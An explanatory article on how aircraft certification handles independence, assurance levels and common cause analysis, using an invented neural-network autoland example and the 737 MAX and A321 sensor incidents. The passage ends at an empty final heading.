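# Independence and partitioning in aircraft safety architectures, and their use with learned components

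## What independence is for in an aircraft system

An airliner depends on many systems whose failure could kill everyone on board. Engineers keep such failures very rare mainly by designing each system so that the failure of one part is not enough to cause them. Two parts do the same job, or one part checks another, and the design relies on their not failing together, a property called independence. A manufacturer has to specify this independence, search for hidden causes that could make the parts fail together, and persuade a regulator that the parts are independent.

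In the United States, the governing rule for large aeroplanes is section 25.1309 of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) airworthiness standards, and in Europe it is CS 25.1309, issued by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a final rule in force since 26 September 2024, revised US criteria that dated from 1970 and brought them closer to those EASA had completed in January 2020, though the two texts still differ in places. EASA's guidance on how to comply is AMC 25.1309, and the FAA's is Advisory Circular 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular's severity classes and probabilities match EASA's.

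### Aircraft, system, item

An aircraft's systems carry out functions such as steering on the ground or guiding a landing. Each system consists of equipment, the boxes that a mechanic can install and remove, and each box contains items, the individual pieces of hardware and software. The boxes also depend on resources. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) lists sensors, electrical power and cooling air among them. Two boxes with nothing else in common may still depend on the same power supply.

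The example used throughout is an invented airliner that lands itself with the help of a camera in its nose. A neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's height, its distance from the runway threshold and its distance to the side of the centreline. The autopilot steers by these estimates. The function is to guide the landing. The camera, computer and autopilot make up the system, and the network is part of one software item within it.

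The network is a learned component, so its behaviour comes from training on data (here, a large collection of labelled runway images) rather than from rules written by an engineer. Its developers freeze it before use, so it does not keep learning in flight. They also state its operational design domain, the range of conditions in which they intend it to work. These might include paved runways with standard markings, a normal approach angle, and light and visibility above some minimum. The example is invented but plausible. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, reviewed 70 articles on artificial intelligence in aerospace and found a cluster of computer-vision applications that were both complex and safety-critical. The uses they found included runway detection and automatic landing.

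### Severity, and the figure of one in a billion

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended. This includes a part that produces wrong output as well as one that stops working. Regulators assign severity to the failure condition rather than to the failure itself. The failure condition is the effect on the aircraft and the people in or near it, given the phase of flight and the surroundings.

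This makes the assessor's job more manageable than it sounds. The circular gives the example of a system that predicts windshear. Its software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. The landing camera is similar. If the estimate disappears at 300 feet and the crew knows it (a loss of availability), they climb away and try again, with more workload and somewhat less margin. If the estimate drifts thirty metres to one side and nobody notices (a loss of integrity), the aircraft may touch down beside the runway, so an undetected wrong output near the ground is catastrophic for this aircraft.

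| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more crew workload | Probable | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less |
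| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less |

One component can appear in several rows. Luettig and colleagues built a prototype that uses a neural network to recognise which lamp someone has plugged into an aircraft computer. They judged that mistaking the colour of an LED had no safety effect, but classed driving another device as though it were an LED as catastrophic because it could start a fire.

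The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from rough estimates, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s the British authority, working on Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Later British requirements assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them, giving 10⁻⁹ each. The FAA adopted the scheme in 1982. It treats the number as an aid to judgement and not as a target accident rate, and it does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ where experience shows that the condition can occur.

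Averaging over flight hours would make a system that works only for the last minute of a ten-hour flight look safer than it is. The FAA therefore applies the requirement per flight when the danger is confined to one phase of flight, so the camera system has to meet a limit of roughly 10⁻⁹ per landing. The manufacturer also cannot claim much credit for bad conditions being uncommon, because the circular usually assigns a probability of 1 to encountering a condition for which the aircraft is designed, such as landing in very low visibility. Low sun over the runway would presumably be treated the same way if it lies inside the operational design domain.

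### The single-failure rule

Section 25.1309(b)(1) requires that a catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. The designer has to assume that any one element will fail during any one flight, however reliable it is. The FAA allows a narrow exception for failures that any experienced person would agree simply do not happen, but the designer cannot use probability calculations to justify it.

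The landing camera cannot work alone because the camera, computer and network form a single chain. A fault anywhere in that chain could send a plausible but wrong position to the autopilot, even if the chain has an excellent test record. Another part of the system has to detect the wrong output or outvote it.

The FAA's definition of a single failure includes any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent ...". Two computers that fail together therefore count as one failure unless the applicant can show that their failures are independent. A drawing of the computers as two separate boxes is not enough to show this.

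The standby direction indicator is a modest instrument, but it is a useful example of what a demonstration of independence must cover. Under EASA's guidance to *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* and the paragraphs after it, the indicator must be independent of the primary one in all foreseeable operating conditions. It must give a reading as soon as the primary source is lost, without any action by the crew. Loss of normal electrical power must not degrade it, and the applicant must show that it works during and after exposure to strong radio fields and after the indirect effects of lightning.

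### Why independence carries the numbers

No test programme can observe a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, because a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers reach the figure by multiplying larger probabilities for which they have evidence. The FAA does this in its guidance on latent failures, which are failures that nobody detects when they occur. It multiplies a one-in-a-thousand chance that the latent failure is already present by a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour for the further failure that would then cause a disaster, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour.

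The multiplication is valid only under a condition. For two channels A and B, the joint failure probability, meaning the chance that both fail on the same demand, is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose two channels each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If they are independent, A's failure does not change the probability that B fails, so P(B given A) is also 10⁻⁵ and the probability that both fail in a one-hour flight is 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the catastrophic limit. If one failure in a hundred instead comes from a cause that disables both channels, P(B given A) rises to about 10⁻² and the joint probability to about 10⁻⁷. This is a thousand times higher than in the independent case and a hundred times the limit, yet testing each channel separately would still give a failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

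More reliable channels are not enough to fix the design. If each channel fails ten times less often but the shared fraction stays at one in a hundred, the joint failure rate is still 10⁻⁸. Adding a third channel exposed to the same shared causes lowers the rate calculated under independence to 10⁻¹⁵, but the actual rate stays at 10⁻⁷. For the original pair to reach 10⁻⁹, shared causes would have to account for fewer than about one channel failure in 11,000. Measuring a fraction that small would require at least 11,000 channel failures. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that takes about a billion channel-hours, which is as infeasible as testing for 10⁻⁹ directly.

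Engineers therefore argue for independence at this level mainly from the design, with tests as supporting evidence. The FAA notes that acceptable probabilities often rest on an assumption of independence, warns that such independence "may not exist in the practical sense", and calls for specific studies to check it.

### Random failures and development errors

The calculations so far have treated failures as random events, which is reasonable for much hardware. A capacitor dries out or a solder joint cracks unpredictably, usually in one unit at a time, and a large fleet provides enough data to estimate a usable failure rate. These rates are still imprecise, so the FAA writes "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ and allows a factor of three.

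A development error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. It is present in every copy of the product from delivery and takes effect whenever the triggering conditions arise. Syiad Al-Duri, an individual commenter in EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), pointed out that such an error can defeat several identical redundant systems without any failure. If two computers run the same landing software and receive an image that it misreads, both return the same wrong position, even though neither has failed. In the formula above, P(B given A) is then 1, and the second computer adds no protection against that error.

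Assigning a probability to such an error is hard because the mistake is either in the product or not, and how often it does harm depends on how often its trigger occurs. Developers don't know that frequency, since they would have removed the mistake if they knew the trigger. They traditionally tried to find every error by testing the system exhaustively. That still works for simple devices, but the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex or highly integrated systems may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests.

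Development assurance takes its place. This is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected their errors. The aerospace standard ARP4754 sets five levels of rigour, based on the severity of the failure condition to which a function could contribute: A (the strictest) for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. A higher level requires more evidence, such as closer tracing of requirements into code and more thorough testing. Engineers assign a level to the function (the FDAL) and to each hardware or software item that implements it (the IDAL). Under certain conditions, independence within the design allows some of these levels to be lower.

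An assurance level reflects how hard people looked for mistakes, and nobody has a way to convert that into mistakes per flight hour. Level A therefore does not mean a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, though the parallel scales might suggest otherwise. When EASA proposed putting assurance levels among the safety objectives of AMC 25.1309, Airbus objected that assigning a level is not a safety objective, and Boeing rightly feared that readers would infer a relationship between the probability of a failure and the assurance level. EASA answered Airbus in the comment-response document that, for development errors, "extremely improbable" translates into a level of confidence in the process, for example level A. It still withdrew the text as too controversial for a routine update, and returned to the development-assurance guidance six years later in *CS-25 Amendment 28* (2023), issued through *ED Decision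 2023/021/R* (2023).

A learned component fits neither treatment well. The network in the landing camera does not wear out, so the usual fleet statistics do not exist for it. Its faults are closer to development errors, but established assurance methods require engineers to trace behaviour to written requirements, and here the training data specify much of the behaviour. Luettig and colleagues give that as one reason why current standards do not apply directly, along with the models' uncertainty and the limits on verifying their internal workings. In 2023, Fenn and colleagues knew of no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for such components and no agreed way to demonstrate their assurance. They mention one published claim to have determined the rates for a safety-critical aviation use, but object that those who made it withheld the method from public scrutiny. Developers can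 count a network's errors on test images, but the result applies only to similar images, and successive frames of one landing approach are too alike to serve as separate trials.

### Three meanings of one word

Engineers use "independence" for three different things, and the landing example separates them.

Two functions are functionally independent when they differ in kind, so a mistake in the requirements for one is unlikely to recur in the other. Suppose an aircraft uses a camera and also receives a radio beam from a transmitter beside the runway. If the people who specified the camera function forgot that snow can hide runway markings, the requirements for the radio receiver would not have the same gap, because the receiver does not use the markings.

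Item development independence holds between pieces of hardware or software that were developed differently. If two teams wrote separate image-processing programs for different processors, a coding error in one would be unlikely to appear in the other. But if both teams worked from a specification that omitted snow-covered runways, both programs would fail on the same snow-covered runway. It is less clear whether two separately trained networks have even this much independence, because models can share errors that don't come from shared code.

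Independence of verification means that the person who checks a piece of work is not the person who produced it. Assurance standards require more of it at higher levels, and it reduces the number of errors left in an item, but it does not make two items fail independently. Two landing computers that run the same carefully checked software still share every mistake the checkers missed. When engineers multiply the failure probabilities of two channels, they are relying on independence between functions or between developments.

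## Setting independence requirements and assurance levels

If a design relies on two parts not failing together, engineers have to write that independence down as a requirement. They do this early in the design because it also determines how much rigour each part needs. Two companion documents from SAE International, a US standards body, describe the procedure. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and systems, and *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) covers the safety assessment that runs alongside it. SAE released both on 20 December 2023, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes equivalents as ED-79B and ED-135. ARP4761A states that other processes may work equally well.

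In the 2023 editions, the general principles for assigning assurance levels stay in ARP4754B, while the detailed assignment activities moved to ARP4761A, according to *ARP4754B Explained*, a guide from Jama Software, which sells requirements tools. The company's *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* notes that these activities now have their own appendix. An applicant who wants a lower level therefore has to keep the argument for it consistent across both documents.

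The FAA's 2011 circular on development assurance still names the previous edition, ARP4754A. EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) names ED-79B as the standard EASA currently accepts, but the memorandum is not binding and does not cover the safety assessment process. EUROCAE's *New Publication* (2026) announced a clarification notice for parts of ED-79B that readers may misinterpret.

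The assignment rules go back to ARP4754A, published in 2010. A Boeing engineer who worked on the draft explained them at a 2008 FAA conference in the slides *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (Beland, 2008), and two research groups later turned the published version into formulas. According to Jama Software, the core development principles carried over intact into the 2023 edition.

### From hazard to failure set

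The procedure starts with a functional hazard assessment. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if the aircraft lost it or if it gave wrong output. They class each resulting failure condition by severity, which sets the starting assurance level. Under ARP4761A, they do this assessment once for the aircraft and again for each system.

Next they work out which combinations of faults would cause each failure condition. Each combination is called a functional failure set, which Beland defines as a single member, or a specific group of members, whose anomalous behaviour leads to the failure condition. A member can be a function, part of a function or an item, and the members may belong to different systems. Anomalous behaviour includes random failures and development errors.

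Engineers usually find failure sets using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition back through the faults that could produce it. Each failure set is a combination of faults that is just enough to cause the condition. *DALculus* (Bieber, Delmas and Seguin, 2011) analyses a small display system with two sensors, two screens and four data links, where losing the data on both screens is hazardous. Even this system has eleven failure sets: the two screens, the two sensors, all four links, and eight combinations of different component types.

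Two landing computers with identical software count as two members for random failures but only one for development errors. A design with duplicated hardware can therefore satisfy the single-failure rule and still have only one member when development errors are considered.

### Two kinds of independence

Functional independence protects against both mistakes in the requirements and misreadings of them. For example, an aircraft on the runway can slow down with its wheel brakes or by reversing the thrust of its engines, and an engineer who specifies the wrong brake pressure does not introduce a mistake into the thrust reversers. But if both functions wait for the same signal that the wheels are on the ground, a mistake in specifying that signal would affect both, and the claim of functional independence would fail. Bieber and colleagues mention one such mistake, a specification that fails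 to distinguish a compressed landing gear from an extended one.

Item development independence covers faults in the programming language or design tools as well as errors in the design itself. Bieber and colleagues give the example of showing fuel quantity on both a computer-driven LCD screen and a purpose-built electromechanical gauge; two LCD screens of the same technology would not be independent in this sense.

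Neither kind implies the other. Physical separation and having a separate team check the work are both good practice, but Beland lists them among the attributes that do not influence the assurance level.

### What the levels may be

Once engineers have claimed independence between the members of a failure set, they can choose between two options.

| Failure condition | One member, or members that are not independent | Option 1 | Option 2 |
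|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | One member at A, the others no lower than C | Two members at B, the others no lower than C |
| Hazardous | B | One member at B, the others no lower than D | Two members at C, the others no lower than D |
| Major | C | One member at C, the others with no fixed minimum | Two members at D, the others with no fixed minimum |

For a catastrophic condition with two independent members, either one member is assigned level A and the other level C, or both are assigned level B. Under either option, each additional member must also meet the level required for its worst individual effect.

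The published 2010 rules agree with the table. In *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues number the levels from 4 (A) to 0 (E). If the failure condition calls for level k, option 1 needs one member at k or above and the rest at k − 2 or above. Option 2 needs two members at k − 1 or above and the rest at k − 2 or above. For a major condition, k is 2, so k − 2 is 0, or level E, which sets no minimum. In its comments to EASA, Thales Avionics gave two larger combinations for catastrophic conditions, A+C+C and B+B+C+C, and both fit the formula.

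A single member at level A is acceptable for a catastrophic condition as far as development errors are concerned, but Beland warns that the authorities may examine it more closely. Bieber and colleagues apply a stricter rule in their own model, which is not in Beland's table. Every failure set must contain at least three mutually independent items for a catastrophic condition and at least two for a hazardous or major one.

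Lowering the assurance level removes specific checks or the need for a separate team to do them. Bieber and colleagues illustrate this with coding objectives from DO-178B, the software standard of the time. At level A, a separate team checks the source code against the detailed requirements and against the software architecture. At level B, only the first check needs a separate team. At level C, the developers may do both checks themselves, and at level D the standard requires neither.

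However many times engineers divide a function, they must stay in the table row for the original failure condition, so a catastrophic condition always needs at least one A or two Bs. This rule forbids what Beland calls "DALgebra", in which engineers replace an A with two Bs and then each B with two Cs, leaving four Cs in place of the A.

### Four combinations

Functions and items receive their assurance levels separately, so an applicant may be able to claim independence between functions without independence between items, or the reverse. The possibilities for a catastrophic condition with two members are as follows.

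| Independence the applicant can claim | Function levels (FDAL) | Item levels (IDAL) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | A | A |
| Functional and item development | A and C, or B and B | A and C, or B and B, after a check of the mixed pairs |
| Functional only | A and C, or B and B | A for the items in common |
| Item development only | A | A and C, or B and B |

Engineers have to check the level of each function against the level of the other function's item. Suppose function 1 is at A and function 2 at C, while the item for function 1 is at C and the item for function 2 is at A. The two function levels look correct together, and so do the two item levels. However, a requirements mistake in function 2 could coincide with a coding mistake in the item for function 1, and both pieces of work had only level C scrutiny. A similar problem arises if both functions are at B and the items are at A and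 C, because a function at B can be paired with the other function's item at C. The engineers then have to raise at least one of the levels.

With functional independence only, two different functions share an item, such as one type of computer. An error in that item could disrupt both functions, so the item is assigned the assurance level of the failure condition. The engineers must also show that partitioning within the computer keeps the functions from interfering with each other. Beland adds that sharing a commercially available computer or network design in this way needs careful consideration at level A.

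Two teams that build separate products from one specification have only item development independence. Because both products depend on the specification being right, the function stays at level A, and only the products can be assigned lower levels.

Engineers can skip much of this for simple parts. If they can completely test or analyse a relay or valve against its requirements and failure conditions, it may count as equivalent to level A. EASA took the same position in its comment-response document.

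### The landing example with conventional parts

Authorities limit the assurance level of learned items, so this example leaves the neural network out of the landing system for now. The aircraft instead follows a radio beam from a transmitter beside the runway. A second function, the cross-check, computes the aircraft's position from satellite and inertial navigation and compares it with the stored position of the runway. If the two disagree near the ground, the cross-check disconnects the automatic landing and signals the crew to climb away.

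Undetected wrong sideways guidance close to the ground is a catastrophic failure condition. One failure set has two members: a beam function that gives a wrong position and a cross-check that fails to detect the error. The two functions have different requirements and run on different equipment, so the engineers claim both kinds of independence. They can assign level A to the beam function and level C to the cross-check, or level B to both.

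The cross-check can also cause harm by itself. A false alarm at 300 feet causes a needless climb and some extra work for the crew. But if the hazard assessment found that a false alarm at 20 feet in fog was hazardous, the cross-check could not be assigned a level below B, which would rule out combining a level A component with a level C cross-check.

The autopilot belongs to another failure set. The cross-check as described only compares positions, so it does not help if the autopilot has the correct position but steers wrongly. The autopilot is then the only member of its set and has to be at level A. The process that integrates the whole system also stays at level A under either option.

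The manufacturer can't justify lower assurance levels by arguing that landings in fog are rare. The rules give some credit for rare outside events, such as the windshear or fire that a protection system exists to deal with. Beland excludes operations that a crew plans from this credit, citing automatic landing as an example.

### Writing the requirement

One process objective in *ARP-4754A* is for developers to capture the independence requirements for functions, systems and items. Each requirement should be specific enough for a test or inspection to show that a design breaks it, which "The two channels shall be independent" is not. Fondazione Bruno Kessler and Boeing (2015) used much more specific, numbered safety requirements for a wheel brake example in their work on checking designs by computer. One names the unwanted event (undetected braking of one wheel, without locking), the phase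 of flight (takeoff) and the permitted likelihood (extremely improbable). An independence requirement also has to name what the two parts must not share.

The landing system might have these two, with invented figures:

- LAND-01: The cross-check shall compute the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline without any input from the beam receiver or its antenna. When a test signal moves the beam 30 metres to one side, the computed distance shall change by less than 1 metre.
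- LAND-02: The beam receiver and the cross-check unit shall have no processor type, source code, software library, compiler or code-generating tool in common, and no person shall write design or code for both.

An inspector can verify the first part of LAND-01 by tracing every input on the wiring and interface drawings, and a test engineer can verify the second part in a bench test. To verify LAND-02, someone compares the two units' parts lists, tool lists and staff records. If they find that both units use the same operating system, the requirement has failed, and the engineers must either replace one copy or treat the operating system as a common item at level A.

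Neither requirement prevents both units from drawing power from the same supply. In Beland's process, engineers send the finished item levels back to the system and aircraft teams, who check that nobody has accidentally introduced a common cause. That check takes a lot of work and has its own methods. The applicant also records the failure sets, the levels and the assumptions behind each claim in the certification plan and the safety assessment.

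### The Boeing 737 MAX

All of these steps depend on the severity that engineers choose at the start. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX. When the angle between the nose and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

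On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor on each aircraft gave falsely high readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

Boeing's hazard assessment classed unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that this classification assumed pilots would recognise the resulting tail movement and counter it in time. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by making the tail move, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading behind the movement. The test pilots therefore did not face the stall warning and the speed and altitude alerts that the same faulty sensor would set off.

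A month later, Indonesia's accident investigators came to a similar view in their final report on the Lion Air crash. They listed the incorrect assumptions about the crew and the reliance on one sensor as contributing factors, and found that the assumptions had made the single sensor appear acceptable. An international panel of aviation authorities, also reporting in October 2019, found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

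In the assignment table, a major condition needs only one member at level C, and the regulation's ban on single failures applies to catastrophic conditions. Once Boeing had classified the failure condition as major, the procedure gave little reason to require a second sensor. A catastrophic classification would have ruled out the design, because one failed sensor could cause the failure condition. More rigorous software development would not have been enough, because MCAS responded to a wrong input as its designers had specified. The redesign that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares the two sensors and disables MCAS when they disagree.

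### Is an argued independence enough?

Even when the severity is classified correctly, the procedure lets a manufacturer do less work on a part by claiming independence that nobody has measured. No calculation can show that two developments at level B are as good as one at level A, because the levels do not convert into probabilities. The manufacturer also saves money by claiming independence. In the illustrative costs that Sorokos and colleagues use, development costs 50 units at level A, 40 at B and 20 at C. Two dependent members at A would cost 100 units, while two independent members would cost 80 if both were at B, or 70 if one were at A and the other at C.

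Software can search for the smallest set of independence claims. Using a program they wrote, Bieber and colleagues found that the display system needed independence between only seven of the 28 possible pairs of parts. With those seven claims, option 1 allowed five of the eight parts to drop from level B to level D. The assigned levels are sensitive to each claim. In another version of the example, where the left-hand parts were independent of the right-hand ones, the right-hand data links could be at level D. If all four links used the same communication protocol, however, every link had to be at level B.

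The Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of regulators' software specialists, commented on the draft in 2008. Beland replied that two items at level B do not easily satisfy level A, since the system and aircraft functions still need development and integration at A. He denied that the rules endorsed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately in the hope of making different mistakes. The drafters also preferred the term "assigning" levels and called "reduction" a misnomer, although moving a part from A to C does reduce the manufacturer's work.

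A better defence is that the benefit of level A is no better measured than that of independence, and if a mistake survives in a single level A part, nothing else can catch it. A second part built differently offers some protection, even if nobody can quantify it. EASA accepts this reasoning, and agreed in its comment-response document that applicants can take credit for functional or item development independence when they assign levels.

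That supports the principle better than it supports treating the two options as equal. Suppose the claim is wrong and both parts contain the same mistake. With A and C, one part was developed at level A, where someone had a good chance of finding the mistake. With B and B, both parts were developed less rigorously than a catastrophic condition would otherwise require. An applicant who doubts the claim should therefore prefer A and C, which is also cheaper on the illustrative costs.

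## Finding shared causes of failure

An independence requirement rules out only the kinds of sharing that its writer thought of. LAND-01 and LAND-02, for example, would still allow the beam receiver and the cross-check unit to sit under the same leaking pipe. Engineers search for such gaps with common cause analysis, which has three parts.

In zonal safety analysis, engineers divide the aircraft into zones, such as the nose or an equipment bay, and ask how the equipment in each zone could damage other equipment nearby. Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt (2014) point out in *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* that most safety analyses start from schematics, which do not cover the effects of physical installation well enough, especially where space is tight. For example, two units drawn far apart on a schematic may be on the same shelf in the aircraft.

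In a particular risks analysis, engineers consider one damaging event at a time, such as a burst tyre, a bird strike or a fragment thrown from a broken engine, and identify everything it could damage. A bird that smashes the airliner's nose may destroy the beam antenna, so the engineers check that the satellite antenna is somewhere else.

Common mode analysis looks for shared causes of failure that physical separation does not prevent. Two parts with the same design mistake or the same wrong input can fail together even if they are at opposite ends of the aircraft.

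### Two frozen sensors that agreed

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 carrying 109 people took off from Bilbao in rain. It had three angle-of-attack sensors of the same model, each with a heated vane that turns with the airflow. According to the interim report of the German accident investigators, the BFU (2015), the first sensor's reading stuck at 4.2° eight minutes after take-off and the second's stuck at 4.6° a minute later, while the third sensor kept working.

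The flight control computers compared each reading with the average of all three and rejected any that differed too much from it, a simple form of voting. As long as the first two sensors passed this test, the computers used only those two. Their stall protection lowers the nose when the angle of attack passes a limit, which falls as the Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. By Mach 0.675 the limit had fallen to 4.2°, below the frozen value of about 4.5° that the computers were using.

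When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down. He pulled the stick back as far as three-quarters of its travel, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute. The captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off about 4,000 feet below the starting height. A minute after the autopilot disconnected, the computers had rejected the third sensor, the only one giving a correct reading.

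The captain had to keep the stick more than halfway back for most of an hour. The crew switched off the unit that processed the third sensor's data, but this changed nothing. Technicians on the ground then worked out that the first two sensors might have frozen, and the crew switched off the second sensor's unit. Because the computers had already rejected the third sensor, this made them change to a mode without the protection, and the aircraft handled normally enough for the crew to use the autopilot again.

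The BFU attended an examination of all three sensors at their manufacturer, which found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. The US Department of Transportation's emergency directive, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes*, attributes the jamming to water that froze under part of the vane.

Multiplying the failure rates of two such sensors in a fault tree would have given a small probability of both failing, but both failed from the same cause, rain followed by a climb into air at −35°C. The third sensor, though identical, kept working, but the two wrong readings outvoted its correct one. A shared cause can therefore defeat redundancy without disabling every copy. The BFU was collecting airline data on how often individual sensors gave constant values, to estimate the chance of a repeat. These data help only if they are combined with counts of how often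 two sensors stick on the same flight.

EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015), since superseded, required airlines to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors with another manufacturer's model, designed to work better in heavy rain. It still allowed the old model in the standby position. An aircraft could therefore have two makes of sensor, but EASA's stated reason for the change was that the old model was more susceptible to bad weather. The two sensors that the computers used by default were still the same model as each other. Another directive, from the US Department of Transportation, required flight control software that is better at detecting blocked sensors, including several blocked at once.

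In 2008, ice stopped the same two sensors on another Airbus, but for a different reason. The Flight Safety Foundation recounts that water entered the sensors when the aircraft, an A320, was rinsed three days before its accident near Perpignan, and that the water froze in flight. Because the water came from rinsing, an analyst who considered only weather would have missed this shared cause.

### One AND gate, worked through

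In a fault tree, an AND gate joins events that must all happen before the event above them can happen. Analysts read sets of failures, called minimal cut sets, off the tree. For every cut set with two or more members, they therefore assume that nothing makes the members fail together.

ARP4761A has an appendix on how to test the assumption of independence. The aviation authorities of Brazil, Europe, the United States and Canada summarise the method in the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. Engineers write down the independence that the gate relies on, which is called an independence principle. They adapt the standard's general list of shared causes to the project and check whether each cause could affect the parts concerned. For each one, they record the effect and either a justification or a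 design change.

The main gate in the landing example has two inputs: the beam function gives a wrong sideways position, and the cross-check fails to detect it. Under the independence principle, no single error or event may cause both. The table lists invented findings for this gate.

| Possible shared cause | What the engineers find | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The specifications are separate, but both use height above the ground | Open until they know where each unit gets its height |
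| Design | No common processor, source code or library | Justified by the parts lists |
| Tools | Different compilers, but both teams test on one signal simulator | Change: the cross-check team also tests with recorded flight data |
| Manufacture | One factory solders both circuit boards | Change: the two boards in an aircraft come from different production batches |
| Installation | Both units stand on one shelf and share a cooling fan | Change: the cross-check unit moves to another bay |
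| Maintenance | One mechanic may adjust both units on the same visit | Change: a second mechanic does the cross-check unit |
| Environment | Lightning and strong radio fields reach both units | Justified by tests in which each unit shuts down and gives no wrong output |
| Shared inputs and resources | One radio altimeter supplies height to both, and one supply powers both | Change: separate sources of height and of power |

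The altimeter is the serious finding, because the beam function and the cross-check both depend on it. The radio beam gives only an angle, so the beam function uses the aircraft's height to estimate the distance it needs to convert that angle into metres. The cross-check starts comparing positions only below 300 feet. If the altimeter sticks at 2,000 feet, the beam function exaggerates every small offset, the autopilot overcorrects, and the cross-check never starts. One failed instrument then produces both inputs of a gate that the fault tree showed as independent, so the design breaks the single-failure rule.

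The engineers change the cross-check so that it takes its height from satellite and inertial navigation and the stored elevation of the runway. They then add a requirement:

- LAND-03: The cross-check shall start comparing positions without any input from the radio altimeter. With the altimeter output held at 2,000 feet, a 30-metre shift of the beam at a true height of 200 feet shall still disconnect the automatic landing.

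Then they ask the questions again, because a change can introduce a new shared cause. The runway's elevation and position come from the same database, but only the cross-check uses that database, so an error in it cannot also corrupt the beam position.

The engineers separate the power supplies because a brief voltage dip in a shared supply could leave both units running with corrupted memory, a failure that belongs to this gate. If a shared supply fails completely, both units stop, and the crew sees this and climbs away. That is a loss of availability and does not belong to this gate.

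### Generating the list of pairs

A real system has too many gates for engineers to find every pair of parts by eye. *Integration of Commonalities in the Paradigm of Model-Based Safety Analysis in Aerospace* (Lanzani, Uliano and Scattolini, PSAM17 conference on probabilistic safety assessment, 2024) describes a way to generate the list by computer.

One method models the system in AltaRica, a language for safety analysis. Each component is working, lost or giving erroneous output, and rules determine how each state affects the components downstream. Software then computes the minimal cut sets. Any two component failures in the same cut set form a critical pair, and the two components are required to be independent.

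The procedure ranks each pair by the smallest cut set that contains it. If that set has two members, a shared cause is enough to produce the failure condition, but if it has three, the third member must fail as well.

Lanzani and colleagues compared two hypothetical flight control architectures, one with two flight control computers and one with three. Each computer contains a command processor and a monitoring processor, and stops sending data if the two disagree. They classed one failure condition, loss of flight data, as hazardous and the other, erroneous flight data, as catastrophic.

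| Result | Two computers | Three computers |
|---|---|---|
| Component failures in the cut sets | 49 | 64 |
| Independence requirements | 657 | 1,607 |
| Pairs whose smallest cut set has two members | 628 | 601 |
| Pairs whose smallest cut set has three members | 29 | 865 |
| Pairs whose smallest cut set has four or more members | 0 | 141 |
| Analogue-to-digital converters needed | 4 | 6 |

The third computer more than doubled the number of requirements, but it slightly reduced the number of pairs in the most dangerous group. It also removed two single failures that could produce erroneous data in the two-computer design. Those failures would rule out the two-computer design for a conventional civil aircraft, so the comparison assumes that the certification standard allows them.

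The method also handles shared resources such as the converters, which turn sensor signals into digital data and can each carry several signals. A second program, DalCulator, computed the smallest number of converters needed to carry all the signals without creating a new single point of failure.

The procedure also gives each pair a preliminary assessment, which deserves less trust. If two components do different jobs, the program reports no reason to suspect a common mode. This rule covers 87 percent of the pairs in both designs, yet components with different jobs can run on the same type of processor. Another rule assumes that no internal fault shared by two components can stop one from giving output and make the other give wrong output, though a single software mistake could plausibly do both. Lanzani and colleagues offer these assessments as early assumptions, not as proof of compliance.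 The list of pairs is more useful, but it covers only the components that someone put in the model.

### What the four authorities agreed

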